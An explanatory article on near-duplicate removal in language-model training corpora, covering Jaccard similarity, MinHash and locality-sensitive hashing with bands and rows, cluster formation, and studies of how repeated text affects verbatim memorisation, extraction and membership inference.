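# Near-duplicate removal with locality-sensitive hashing and verbatim memorisation in language models

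## What is deduplication meant to prevent?

Deduplication removes repeated text from the data used to train a language model, a program that predicts text. Developers collect a corpus, nowadays mostly web pages reduced to plain text, and split each page into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure does not distinguish between learning how English works and memorising a page, so if a sentence appears ten thousand times, training adjusts the model ten thousand times towards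 producing that exact sentence.

C4 is a corpus of 360 million web documents that Google researchers built from Common Crawl. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that C4 contained a 61-word sentence of garbled advice on wedding design, beginning "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements, and follow the current trends". The sentence appears word for word 61,036 times in C4's training data and another 61 times in the data held back for testing, even though C4's builders had already tried to remove repeated paragraphs.

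### Where the copies come from

Much of the repetition arises by accident during collection, because crawlers revisit the same addresses and one page often sits at several addresses. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic websites, reports that 786 million documents extracted from many successive crawls contained only 111 million different texts. *Olmo 3* reports that, for the general web, 67% of the 38.7 billion documents left after a first round of filtering were exact copies of others.

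People and programs create other copies. A standard example, given in Stanford course slides, is the mirror site, which hosts the same pages at a second address. Licences and automatic replies recur for legal or practical reasons. Shops and travel agents fill in templates. Lee and colleagues show two C4 pages that advertise holiday flights in the same words, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik. News agencies sell one article to many papers, which change only the first line. The amount of duplication varies between corpora. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which describes a project to build an Armenian language model, reports that one deduplication recipe removed 22.4% of the Armenian documents but only 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler. It attributes the difference to Armenian news sites.

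The most heavily copied documents are mostly worthless. *CMASS* (2026) lists the twenty largest groups of identical documents in ClimbMix, another training corpus, and they are overwhelmingly website boilerplate and pages where text extraction failed. Short documents are far more likely to have a duplicate: 19.68% of those under 32 tokens do, compared with 0.32% of those above 16,384.

Developers remove duplicated text for several reasons, and preventing memorisation is not always one of them. Training on copies uses extra computing time. Copies can also inflate test scores, because a model may have trained on a near-copy of a test document. Lee and colleagues found an approximate match in the training set for 14.4% of the test articles in RealNews, a corpus of news pages. *Olmo 3* explains its deduplication in terms of training efficiency and the quality of repeated pages. A developer with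 those aims may accept a setting that leaves plenty of text for a model to memorise.

### How alike are two documents?

A computer can easily find identical documents by turning each one into a short code, called a hash, and looking for matches. This fails for the two flight advertisements because changing even one letter gives a different hash, so developers need a measure of partial similarity.

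The usual measure treats a document as the set of its shingles, which are runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. Because this is a set, how often a shingle occurs within one document makes no difference. *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (1997) gives the example "a rose is a rose is a rose", which contains five runs of four words but only three distinct shingles, because two of the runs occur twice.

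The Jaccard similarity of two documents, written s, is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either. For shingle sets A and B,

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The similarity s runs from 0, for sets with nothing in common, to 1, for identical sets. The sentence "the ferry leaves the island at noon on Sunday" has nine words, which give seven three-word shingles. Changing "Sunday" to "Monday" affects only the last shingle, "noon on Sunday", so the two sentences share six of the eight shingles that occur in either, and s = 6/8 = 0.75. Changing "island" to "harbour" instead affects the three shingles that contain "island", so the sentences share four shingles out of ten, and s = 4/10 = 0.4.

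One word changed in both cases, but the similarity was 0.75 or 0.4 depending on the word's position. Position makes almost no difference in long documents, so Jaccard similarity suits whole pages much better than sentences. For example, a 500-word page has 496 five-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so s is 491/501, or 0.98, assuming that no shingle occurs twice.

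Large datasets contain too many documents to compute the similarity of every pair. After removing exact copies, *Olmo 3* had 12.8 billion documents left, which form about 80 billion billion pairs. Developers therefore estimate similarity from short fingerprints called MinHashes, which they sort into bands and rows so that most dissimilar pairs are never compared.

### Four things that people call a duplicate

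Two documents are identical only if they match character for character, including whitespace. Two of the largest groups of identical documents in *CMASS* contain the same visible text but are separate because they differ by one whitespace character.

A near-duplicate is a whole document that is almost the same as another. Examples include flight advertisements with almost the same text, or a news agency story published by two newspapers. Lee and colleagues classed 3.04% of the training documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews as near-duplicates.

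Identical passages can also appear inside documents that otherwise differ. Suppose the wedding sentence appears on two unrelated pages of 1,000 words each. With five-word shingles, the pages share 57 shingles out of 1,935, so their similarity is about 0.03, and no sensible comparison of whole documents would pair them. Developers therefore search for repeated strings directly. Lee and colleagues looked for runs of at least 50 tokens that occur in more than one place, and found that 7.18% of all the tokens in C4 lay inside one. This figure is not directly comparable with the 3.04% for near-duplicates, which counts documents rather than tokens, but the two do show that a corpus can hold few near-duplicates and still contain a lot of repeated text.

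A fuzzy duplicate is a passage that repeats another with some tokens changed, added or moved. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, argue that models also memorise from fuzzy duplicates, and that ordinary deduplication leaves them in place. A search for exact strings can miss a fuzzy duplicate because no unbroken run of matching tokens is long enough. A comparison of whole documents can miss it because the documents may have little else in common.

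Duplicates could also include texts that share only a meaning. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that translations and other documents with the same content act increasingly like exact copies as models grow more capable. They are concerned with redundant training signals in general, but for word-for-word copying, the wording seems to matter most. Shilov and colleagues found that fuzzy duplicates that kept the original's meaning increased memorisation only marginally more than those that did not.

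### When has a model memorised a text?

Verbatim memorisation is a model's ability to output a long passage exactly as it appeared in the training data. It became a legal matter in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, the complaint included a 127-page exhibit showing that GPT-4, when given the opening sentences of Times articles, reproduced large parts of the originals. Researchers have three main ways to measure how much memorised text a model outputs, or could output.

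One way to measure memorisation is to let the model write without a prompt and search the output for text copied from the training data. Lee and colleagues generated 100,000 samples of up to 512 tokens. They counted a token as memorised if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that occurs exactly in the training data. This method comes close to measuring accidental copying, but it can only detect copying that appears in the samples.

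A more thorough test prompts the model with the beginning of a training passage. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model, always choosing the most likely next token, produces it when prompted with k tokens that immediately precede it in the training data. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits. In their experiments, they withheld the last 50 tokens of each passage, about 25 words, and accepted only an exact completion.

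Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data, using the probabilities the model assigns to the text rather than any copy it produces. A high probability alone is weak evidence, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. The strongest attacks therefore train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the model under attack resembles. Researchers usually report success as an "area under the curve" (AUC), the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random outside text; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shilov and colleagues mainly use AUC. They planted synthetic passages in the training data of several models and measured how much easier membership inference became as they added exact or fuzzy copies.

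### Why the measures disagree

The amount of copying depends heavily on the prompt. When the model that Lee and colleagues trained on ordinary C4 generated text without a prompt, less than 2% of its tokens were copied. When they gave it the first 32 tokens of training documents that had duplicates, it reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time, though this test also accepted continuations that were only close to the original. Longer prompts also increase copying. Using a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of the sequences from a six-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context, and 65% from the same model with 450. A low count may therefore only mean that the test didn't use the right prompts.

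Copying can also be overcounted, because a good model can sometimes predict text it has not memorised. The Stanford AI Lab describes a model that exactly completed a list of medical abbreviations that occurred once in its training data. An earlier version of the model, saved before training had reached that passage, completed it too. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured how common this is, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages that a model had trained on and 5,000 written after its training data ended. With ten-token endings, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the rate expected from predictability alone was 1.84%, about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. This is a good reason to trust experiments that require 50 matching tokens over those that accept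 ten.

Showing that a text was in the training data is a weaker finding than extracting it from the model. If a model reliably reproduces a passage it could not have guessed, the passage must have been in the training data, but *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that a passage can be in the training data without being extractable. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) picked out the 1,000 texts that their attack most confidently flagged as training data. Of these, 713 were, but the researchers could not realistically extract any, since even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

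Cooper and colleagues found the same gap between memorisation and output in a single book. By their test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The rest of the memorised text was detectable in the model's probabilities but would not be expected to appear in its output within that many attempts.

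The measures sometimes move together. Shilov and colleagues also ran an extraction test that accepted approximate copies, and fuzzy duplicates raised extraction about as much as they raised membership inference. Their passages appeared in the data several times, whereas the model in the Hayes experiment went through its data once. Repetition may make the two measures move together, though neither experiment was designed to test that. Either way, a change to a corpus need not lower all three measures by the same factor.

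### Private text, harmful text and the rest

Private text is information about an identifiable person that its source did not intend for the public. *Olmo 3* applies roughly this rule to the PDF documents in its corpus. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but people publish conference papers, so the developers keep the paper and discard the statement. But Lee and colleagues note that even public details can violate someone's expectations when they appear in a surprising context. They use a broader definition from the research literature, under which a model should reveal nothing that distinguishes its training set from another of the same sort.

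Harmful text is text that can do damage when a model repeats it, whether or not it concerns anyone in particular. Working instructions for a weapon are an example.

Hardly any of the measurements above make these distinctions. A licence notice counts as much as a medical record in the 50-token tests. Lee and colleagues say they treat all copied text as a problem, including common phrases and famous quotations that one might want a model to know, and they had the impression that much of what their models copied was fairly innocuous. A fall in total copying could therefore come entirely from advertisements and boilerplate.

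The first question is whether removing repeated text makes a model copy less at all. The second is how the settings affect what gets removed. The standard tool deletes a document only if it is similar enough to another, and the developer decides how similar is enough by choosing the numbers of bands and rows. Whether the tool removes the flight advertisements depends on that choice.

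## How do bands and rows set the chance that two documents are merged?

The two flight advertisements share most of their words, but their Jaccard similarity s is only about 0.3. Ignoring punctuation, they share 19 of the 64 five-word shingles that occur in either text. The similarity is low because the texts are short, at about 45 words, and the changes are scattered through them.

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) finds similar documents without comparing every pair. The probability that two documents match rises with their similarity, s. The numbers of bands and rows determine at what similarity this probability rises and how steeply.

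### Why one MinHash agrees with probability s

The two ferry sentences that differ only in "Sunday" and "Monday" contain eight different three-word shingles between them, and six of these occur in both. If each of the eight gets a random number, a sentence's MinHash is the smallest number among its own seven shingles.

The two sentences have the same MinHash if both contain the shingle with the smallest number of all eight. If that shingle is "noon on Sunday", which only one sentence contains, the MinHashes differ. Each of the eight shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the MinHashes agree with probability 6/8, which is s.

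The same argument works for any two sets of shingles, A and B. The shingle with the smallest number is equally likely to be any member of A ∪ B, and the MinHashes agree exactly when it lies in A ∩ B. They therefore agree with probability |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, or s. This proof goes back to Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997). Broder worked on the search engine AltaVista, and in *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents* (2000) he recalls a colleague's complaint that half the first page of results was often variants of one document.

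In practice, a computer runs each shingle through a hash function and keeps the smallest result. The function always gives the same number for the same shingle, so the computer can process each document separately and compare the results later.

Comparing one MinHash from each of two documents gives only a match or a mismatch, which is very little information about s. Developers therefore compute many MinHashes per document, each with a different hash function, and the list of results is the document's signature. The fraction of positions at which two signatures match is an estimate of s. Short signatures give poor estimates. In an example from *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of the 2011 textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, two sets with a similarity of 2/3 have identical signatures when only two hash functions are used, so their estimated similarity is 1. Broder considered 100 values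 reasonable and 200 more than enough.

Signatures make each comparison cheap, but they don't reduce the number of pairs, which is half a trillion for a million documents.

### What makes a hash locality-sensitive

Indyk and Motwani, in *Approximate Nearest Neighbors* (1998), introduced locality-sensitive hashing, in which similar items are more likely than dissimilar ones to receive the same value. Their definition uses two distances and two probabilities. For documents, the distance is 1 − s. Choose a short distance d₁ and a longer distance d₂. A family of hash functions is (d₁, d₂, p₁, p₂)-sensitive if a function drawn at random from it meets two conditions:

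- Two items at distance d₁ or less receive the same value with probability at least p₁.
- Two items at distance d₂ or more receive the same value with probability at most p₂.

The family is useful only if p₁ is larger than p₂. The definition places no condition on pairs between the two distances.

Two documents' MinHash values agree with probability s, so MinHash satisfies the definition for any choice of distances, with p₁ = 1 − d₁ and p₂ = 1 − d₂. For example, if d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is 0.7, pairs with s of at least 0.8 agree with probability at least 0.8, and pairs with s of at most 0.3 agree with probability at most 0.3. Indyk and Motwani applied their framework to Broder's measure of similarity.

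A single MinHash is too unreliable a basis for deleting documents, because it would match 30% of pairs with similarity s = 0.3 and miss 20% of pairs with s = 0.8. Combining many MinHashes in bands and rows widens the gap between the match probabilities of low- and high-similarity pairs, which is called amplification.

### Rows make a match rarer and bands make it more common

A band is a group of r MinHashes, its rows, and it matches only if all r agree. This is the AND construction. The hash functions are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and a band matches with probability

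s^r.

Rows lower every probability, but they lower small ones much more. With two rows, 0.8 falls to 0.64, while 0.3 falls to 0.09.

The OR construction accepts a pair if at least one of b bands matches. One band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r, and all b fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The match probability is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Suppose there are b = 3 bands of r = 2 rows, so each document has six MinHashes. For a pair with s = 0.8, one band fails to match with probability 0.36, and all three fail with probability 0.36³, or about 0.05. The pair therefore matches with probability 0.95. For a pair with s = 0.3, such as the flight advertisements, one band fails with probability 0.91, and all three fail with probability 0.91³, or about 0.75, so the pair matches with probability 0.25.

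Applying the OR first gives a different result. Each group then contains three MinHashes and succeeds if at least one of them agrees, and two such groups must both succeed. The formula becomes (1 − (1 − s)^b)^r. The probabilities below are calculated from the formulas.

| Construction | s = 0.8 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One MinHash | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| AND only, r = 2 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| OR only, b = 3 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
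| AND, then OR | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| OR, then AND | 0.98 | 0.43 |

With the same six MinHashes, putting the OR first misses fewer similar pairs but matches many more dissimilar ones. *Finding Similar Items* shows the same trade-off with 16 MinHashes in a four-by-four arrangement. AND then OR matches a pair with probability 0.88 at s = 0.8 and 0.10 at s = 0.4, whereas OR then AND does so with probability 0.99 and 0.57.

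Putting the AND first also makes matching pairs faster to find. A computer can join the r values of a band into one key and put the document in the bucket for that key. Documents that agree in the whole band land in the same bucket, so the computer never has to list the far more numerous pairs that agree in a single row. Each band has its own set of buckets, and a pair that shares a bucket in any band is a match.

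Developers can also require more than one matching band. The AltaVista filter that Broder describes divided 84 MinHashes into six groups of 14 and required at least two groups to match. A pair with similarity below 0.77 passed with probability under 0.01. By the formula above, requiring only one matching group would raise the probability to about 0.14 for a pair at 0.77. Language-model developers generally use the plain OR rule, under which one matching band is enough.

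### The S-shaped curve

The match probability stays close to 0 for dissimilar pairs, then rises steeply as the similarity s increases and levels off near 1. With 20 bands of five rows, the probability is 0.05 at s = 0.3, 0.19 at 0.4, 0.80 at 0.6 and 0.98 at 0.7.

A common formula for the position of the climb is

s ≈ (1/b)^(1/r).

At this similarity, s^r equals 1/b, so a pair matches in one band on average. The probability that it matches in none is (1 − 1/b)^b, which approaches 1/e, or 0.37, as b grows, so the match probability at the threshold is about 0.63 when there are many bands. It is somewhat higher when there are few. In the toy case, the threshold is 0.58 and the match probability there is 0.70.

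The word "threshold" is slightly misleading, because more than a third of the pairs whose similarity equals the formula's value are missed. *Finding Similar Items* defines the threshold as the similarity at which half of pairs match, and treats the formula as an approximation. For 20 bands of five rows, the formula gives 0.55, while the true halfway point is 0.51.

The effects of r and b are easiest to see by changing them one at a time. These figures are again calculations.

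| Rows per band (r) | Bands (b) | MinHashes per document | (1/b)^(1/r) | Match at s = 0.3 | Match at s = 0.5 | Match at s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.047 | 0.47 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 0.48 | 0.093 | 0.72 | over 0.9999 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.74 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.79 | 0.00006 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.0006 | 0.09 | over 0.9999 |

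Raising b moves the curve to the left, so the tool misses fewer similar pairs but matches more dissimilar ones. Raising r moves the curve to the right and has the opposite effects. With 100 MinHashes, going from five rows per band to ten cuts the number of bands from 20 to ten, and the share of pairs missed at s = 0.8 rises from about one in 3,000 to almost a third. Keeping both false matches and missed pairs low requires raising both b and r, which takes more MinHashes. The last row of the table uses ten times as many as the first.

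False matches also slow the tool down if it checks each one. Suppose that every pair among a million documents has a similarity of 0.01. With 20 bands of one row each, 18% of the pairs would match, which is about 90 billion pairs to check. With five rows per band, about a thousand pairs would match.

Har-Peled, Indyk and Motwani (2012), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor*, give a recipe for choosing the number of bands and the number of rows per band, r. The first step is to make r large enough that a dissimilar pair matches in a given band with probability at most 1 divided by the number of documents. For a million documents, with pairs at s = 0.3 counting as dissimilar, r is 12. A pair at s = 0.8 then matches in a given band with probability 0.069. The second step is to use about 1/0.069 bands, or 15, so that such a pair matches in at least one with probability 0.66. That misses a third of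 these pairs, but tripling the bands to 45 raises the probability to 0.96.

The recipe is for fast searching, where a missed neighbour may not matter much. The textbook advises setting the threshold below the similarity developers care about to avoid missing pairs, or above it if speed matters more. Developers who deduplicate to prevent memorisation have more reason to set it lower, since every missed copy stays in the training data.

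The numbers of bands (b) and rows (r) affect the match probability only for documents that differ. Identical documents have similarity s = 1, so s^r = 1 for every r, and the match probability is 1 − (1 − 1)^b = 1 even at very strict settings.

Documents with s = 1 can still differ. Broder gives the sequences "a c a b a" and "a b a c a", which contain the same four two-token shingles in a different order. Longer shingles make such coincidences rarer, but they make s more sensitive to small changes.

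### From a match to a deletion

A pair that shares a bucket is only a candidate. In the verification step, the tool compares the two documents more directly before treating them as copies. *Finding Similar Items* suggests checking the fraction of components on which the two full signatures agree and then, if necessary, comparing the documents themselves.

For this check, Lee and colleagues required an edit similarity above 0.8. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. Edit similarity is 1 minus the ratio of that distance to the length of the longer text. Unlike Jaccard similarity, it counts a changed word once, however many shingles contain that word.

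If the tool verifies each match before linking the documents, the chance that it directly links a pair that would pass the check is the pair's match probability. It never directly links a pair that would fail. Without verification, any accidental match can lead the tool to delete a document that has no real copy.

Verification can remove false matches but cannot recover missed pairs. The flight advertisements are nine word edits apart and the longer one has 46 words, so their edit similarity is 0.804, just enough to pass. But with the 450 bands of 20 rows that Lee and colleagues used, a pair with s = 19/64 has only about a one in 80 million chance of matching, so the tool would almost never compare them.

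Lee and colleagues nevertheless present the two advertisements as near-duplicates that their method found. This is probably because the tool next groups pairs into clusters. It links every two documents that matched and passed verification. Documents connected by a chain of links form a cluster, even if they did not match directly. The developer then keeps one document from each cluster and deletes the rest. If a cluster included both training and test documents, Lee and colleagues preferred to keep a copy in the test data.

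Lee and colleagues found that most clusters in C4 were pairs. There were 1.8 million of these, but 280 clusters had more than 5,000 documents each, and the largest had 250,933. Broder reports an earlier experiment on 30 million web pages. Grouping pages with a similarity of at least 0.5 produced 3.6 million clusters, 2.1 million of which contained only identical pages.

### How chains merge documents that are not alike

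If document A is similar to B and B is similar to C, A and C may still not be similar. Broder observes that consecutive versions of a paper may be roughly the same while version 100 is far from version 1. A cluster includes any documents connected by a chain of matched pairs, so two documents in the same cluster can be very different.

A chain of matches could easily have linked the flight advertisements. An advertisement identical to the Halifax one except for the first month would share 36 of 46 shingles with it, so s would be 0.78 and the two would match with a probability of about 0.96 at Lee and colleagues' setting. Another page might differ from that one only in the number of flights, and so on until the chain reached the Maui advertisement. Lee and colleagues do not trace the links, so this is an inference from the formula and the printed text, but a direct match between the Halifax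 and Maui advertisements is so unlikely that a chain is a much better explanation.

Here the chain gave the result a developer would want. But suppose a 500-word page exists in 501 versions, each replacing one more word of the original. Neighbouring versions have a similarity of at least 0.98, so almost any reasonable setting links them, and verification should not reject the links. All 501 versions are then merged and the developer keeps only one, even though the last version contains none of the original words.

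A single false match can also join two large clusters. Suppose each has 100 documents, and every pair of documents across the two clusters has a similarity of 0.3. With 15 bands of 12 rows, each pair matches with a probability of only 0.000008. But there are 10,000 pairs, so the chance that at least one matches could be as high as 8%. If the tool skipped verification, a single match would make it keep only one of the 200 documents.

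Broder describes another way to form clusters, which compares each new document with a representative of every existing cluster, such as its first member. The document joins a cluster if it is similar enough to the representative, and otherwise starts its own. If the representative never changes, long chains cannot form, because every member has to resemble the same document. But the result depends on which documents the tool processes first.

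### Large clusters give a document several chances

A document joins a cluster if it is linked to any one member, even if it doesn't match the others. The more near-duplicates a document has, the more likely it is to end up in a cluster.

Multiplying probabilities gives the benefit of having several neighbours only if each gives a page an independent chance of a match. With 20 bands of five rows, a page matches another at s = 0.5 with probability 0.47. Under that assumption, a page with ten such neighbours would miss all ten with probability 0.53¹⁰, or about 0.002.

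But the page's chances of matching each neighbour are not independent because, as Broder explains, the tool chooses its hash functions once and uses them for every document. If the ten neighbours are identical to one another, they have identical signatures, so the page matches all of them or none, and its chance of being in the cluster is still 0.47.

Pages from a template fall between these cases. Suppose each page has 300 shingles, 200 from the template and 100 that occur on no other page. Two such pages share 200 of their 400 distinct shingles, so s = 0.5. In any given row, a page's smallest hash value has a one-in-three chance of coming from one of its 100 unique shingles. If it does, the page cannot agree with any other page in that row, however many copies of the template exist.

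This puts a ceiling on the benefit. A page can match in a band only if all of its smallest values come from the template, which has probability (2/3)^r. The chance that it matches at least one other page therefore cannot exceed

1 − (1 − (2/3)^r)^b.

With 20 bands of five rows, the ceiling is 0.94, so in a group of 1,000 such pages, about 60 or more would on average match nothing and stay in the training data. With the same 100 MinHashes in ten bands of ten rows, the ceiling falls to 0.16, and about 840 or more would stay.

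## How much does repetition raise the chance that a passage is reproduced?

Even a good setting leaves some of the template pages in the training data. How much this matters depends on how quickly the model's copying falls as copies are removed. The measured relationship is much steeper than proportional in some ranges and almost flat in others, so removing 94% of the copies won't necessarily remove 94% of the copying.

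### When the model writes without a prompt

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) studied existing models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They had each model generate text freely and counted how often 100-character strings from the training data appeared. They then scaled the counts to an output as large as the training data. At that scale, a model that had memorised its corpus perfectly would produce a string ten times if the corpus contained it ten times.

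On average, models generated a string that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a string that appeared once, or about 100 times as often per copy. This steep rise appeared at every model size and string length tested, and with every method of choosing the next token. Even so, every model fell far short of perfect memorisation, especially for strings with few copies.

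These models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the factor of 1,000 may not apply to current ones. The results are also puzzling. If ten times the copies means 1,000 times the output, and the relationship is equally steep throughout that range, doubling the copies should multiply the output by about eight. But Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs, or complete passes through the training data, only tripled the output, even though it also doubles how often the model trains on each string.

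One possible reason is that heavily copied strings, such as menus and licence notices, are easy to predict, which would make models reproduce them more often at any copy count. Extra epochs also space the repetitions differently, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

### When the prompt supplies the beginning

Carlini and colleagues tested the same relationship by prompting GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to six billion parameters, with text from their training corpus, the Pile. They grouped passages by number of copies, in narrow ranges from two copies to about 900, with 1,000 passages of each length per group. As in their other tests, they counted a passage as reproduced only if the model's 50-token completion matched the original exactly.

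The share of passages completed rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so each tenfold increase in copies added roughly the same number of percentage points. With 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of the passages that had 100 copies. Passages with only a few copies were rarely completed. The passages' predictability explains only a small part of the overall completion rate. GPT-2 XL, which is about the same size as the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo but was trained on a different corpus, completed about 6% of the same test passages, while GPT-Neo completed 40%.

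The two teams measured different things, and their curves look incompatible. The unprompted rate rises a thousandfold between one copy and ten, whereas the log-linear curve rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in copies, whether from two to 20 or from 40 to 400.

To produce a passage without a prompt, a model has to write the beginning by chance and then continue correctly. Extra copies make both steps more likely. When a prompt supplies the beginning, extra copies can only help with the continuation. The studies also counted different things. Carlini and colleagues counted each reproduced passage once, so their curve cannot go above 100%, whereas Kandpal and colleagues counted outputs, in which the same string can appear thousands of times.

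The way the model picks tokens also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives each correct token in a 50-token ending a probability of 0.90 after one copy and 0.986 after ten. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, its chance of producing the whole ending rises nearly a hundredfold, from 0.90⁵⁰, or about 0.005, to 0.986⁵⁰, or about 0.49. If the ten copies also make the beginning ten times as likely, the passage comes out almost 1,000 times as often. The prompted test would show no change, because it always takes the most likely token and so completes the passage in both cases.

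This arithmetic shows that one model could produce both curves, though it doesn't prove that this is what happened. It also suggests that developers should use the unprompted curve to estimate how much copying users will come across by accident, and the prompted curve to estimate how much someone could extract if they already had the beginning of a text.

Neither experiment controlled which texts had many copies. Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem when they repeated their test on T5, a family of Google models that fill in deleted tokens. T5 reproduced at least 6.2% of passages with 138 to 158 copies, but less than 5.1% of passages with 159 to 196 copies. The researchers read the passages and found that those in the first group were mainly whitespace.

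### Assigning the number of copies at random

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by choosing at random how many times each text would appear. They trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, Wikipedia passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into this corpus, each 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. For some smaller sets of texts, they used only 0, 1, 16 and 256. For comparison, they trained otherwise identical models without the insertions.

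The design makes the copy counts unusually trustworthy. Before inserting any copies, Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the texts. They placed each copy between two ordinary documents and made sure it was never split. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, too little to damage the models' general abilities.

The table gives their membership inference results, as AUCs, after training on 500 billion tokens. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack is the simplest they tried and uses only the probability the model assigns to the text. The book passages are 1,000 characters long and come from rarely downloaded books. The test questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

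| Text and model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages, 1B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.999 |
| Book passages, 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| Book passages, 8B without insertions | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Test questions, 1B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Test questions, 8B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

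The model in the third row had no inserted passages to memorise, so its scores show how far results differ from 0.5 by chance. Compared with that baseline, this attack could barely detect a book passage that was inserted once. A stronger attack did better at four copies, with an AUC of 0.62 for the larger model, but reached only 0.545 at one copy.

For the larger model, cutting a book passage from 256 copies to 64 barely changes the test score. Cutting it from 64 to 16 lowers the score a lot, and going down to four brings it close to guessing. If this pattern holds for other text, a deduplication tool that removes three quarters of the copies could have almost no effect or a large one, depending on how many there were to begin with. In the earlier example, the 60 template pages left by 20 bands of five rows would be near the top of the curve, at least for the wording they all share.

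Exact copying requires more repetition than detection does. Wei and colleagues also gave their models the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether they reproduced the next 100 exactly. For the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies measurably raised the probability the model assigned to the text, but exact completions became more common only at 16 copies. This matches the earlier finding that a text can be detectable without being extractable.

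### Larger models need fewer copies

In the table, the larger model scores the same on book passages with 16 copies as the smaller model does with 64. About seven times as many parameters therefore had roughly the same effect as four times as many copies. Two points from one experiment are too few for a general rule, but Carlini and colleagues also found that larger models reproduce more. In their sample, which over-represented repeated text, a tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of passages extracted.

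The effect also appears in more recent models. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared two sizes of OLMo 3 trained on identical data, measuring how much code each had memorised specifically because of additional training on it. The seven-billion-parameter model had memorised up to 50% less than the larger one.

A larger model can store more, but that alone doesn't explain why it needs fewer repetitions to memorise a passage. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied this with 100,000 random strings, each made of 100 ones and zeros. Random strings have no grammar or meaning, so a model cannot learn them faster by understanding language better. Larger models still needed to see the strings fewer times to memorise them.

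When the researchers replaced the strings with a new set partway through training, the models learned the new strings faster than they had learned the first ones, apparently because memorising the first set had made them better at memorising. After the switch, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, correctly predicted at least 90% of the digits in some strings after a single presentation.

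If language models behave in the same way, repeated text could make them quicker to memorise text that appears only once. Removing duplicates would then also slow the memorisation of this unrepeated text. That is speculation, since the experiment used small models and no real text.

### The size of the corpus and the order of training

The effect of a given number of copies depends on the size of the corpus. Wei and colleagues found that, on nearly every test, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when they trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. They conclude that developers can dilute sensitive text by training on more data. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in the smaller corpus would have the same effect as 80 in the larger one.

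Dilution only works if the number of copies stays fixed while the corpus grows. That was true in the dilution experiment, but a developer who collects twice as many web pages will usually collect more copies of the same licence notice too. Deduplication can work against dilution because it makes the corpus smaller, so a developer who wants to train for just as long has to go through the remaining text more often. The figure from Kandpal and colleagues suggests that doubling the number of passes would triple how often the model outputs each remaining string unprompted, though removing the string's extra copies could easily have a larger effect in the other direction.

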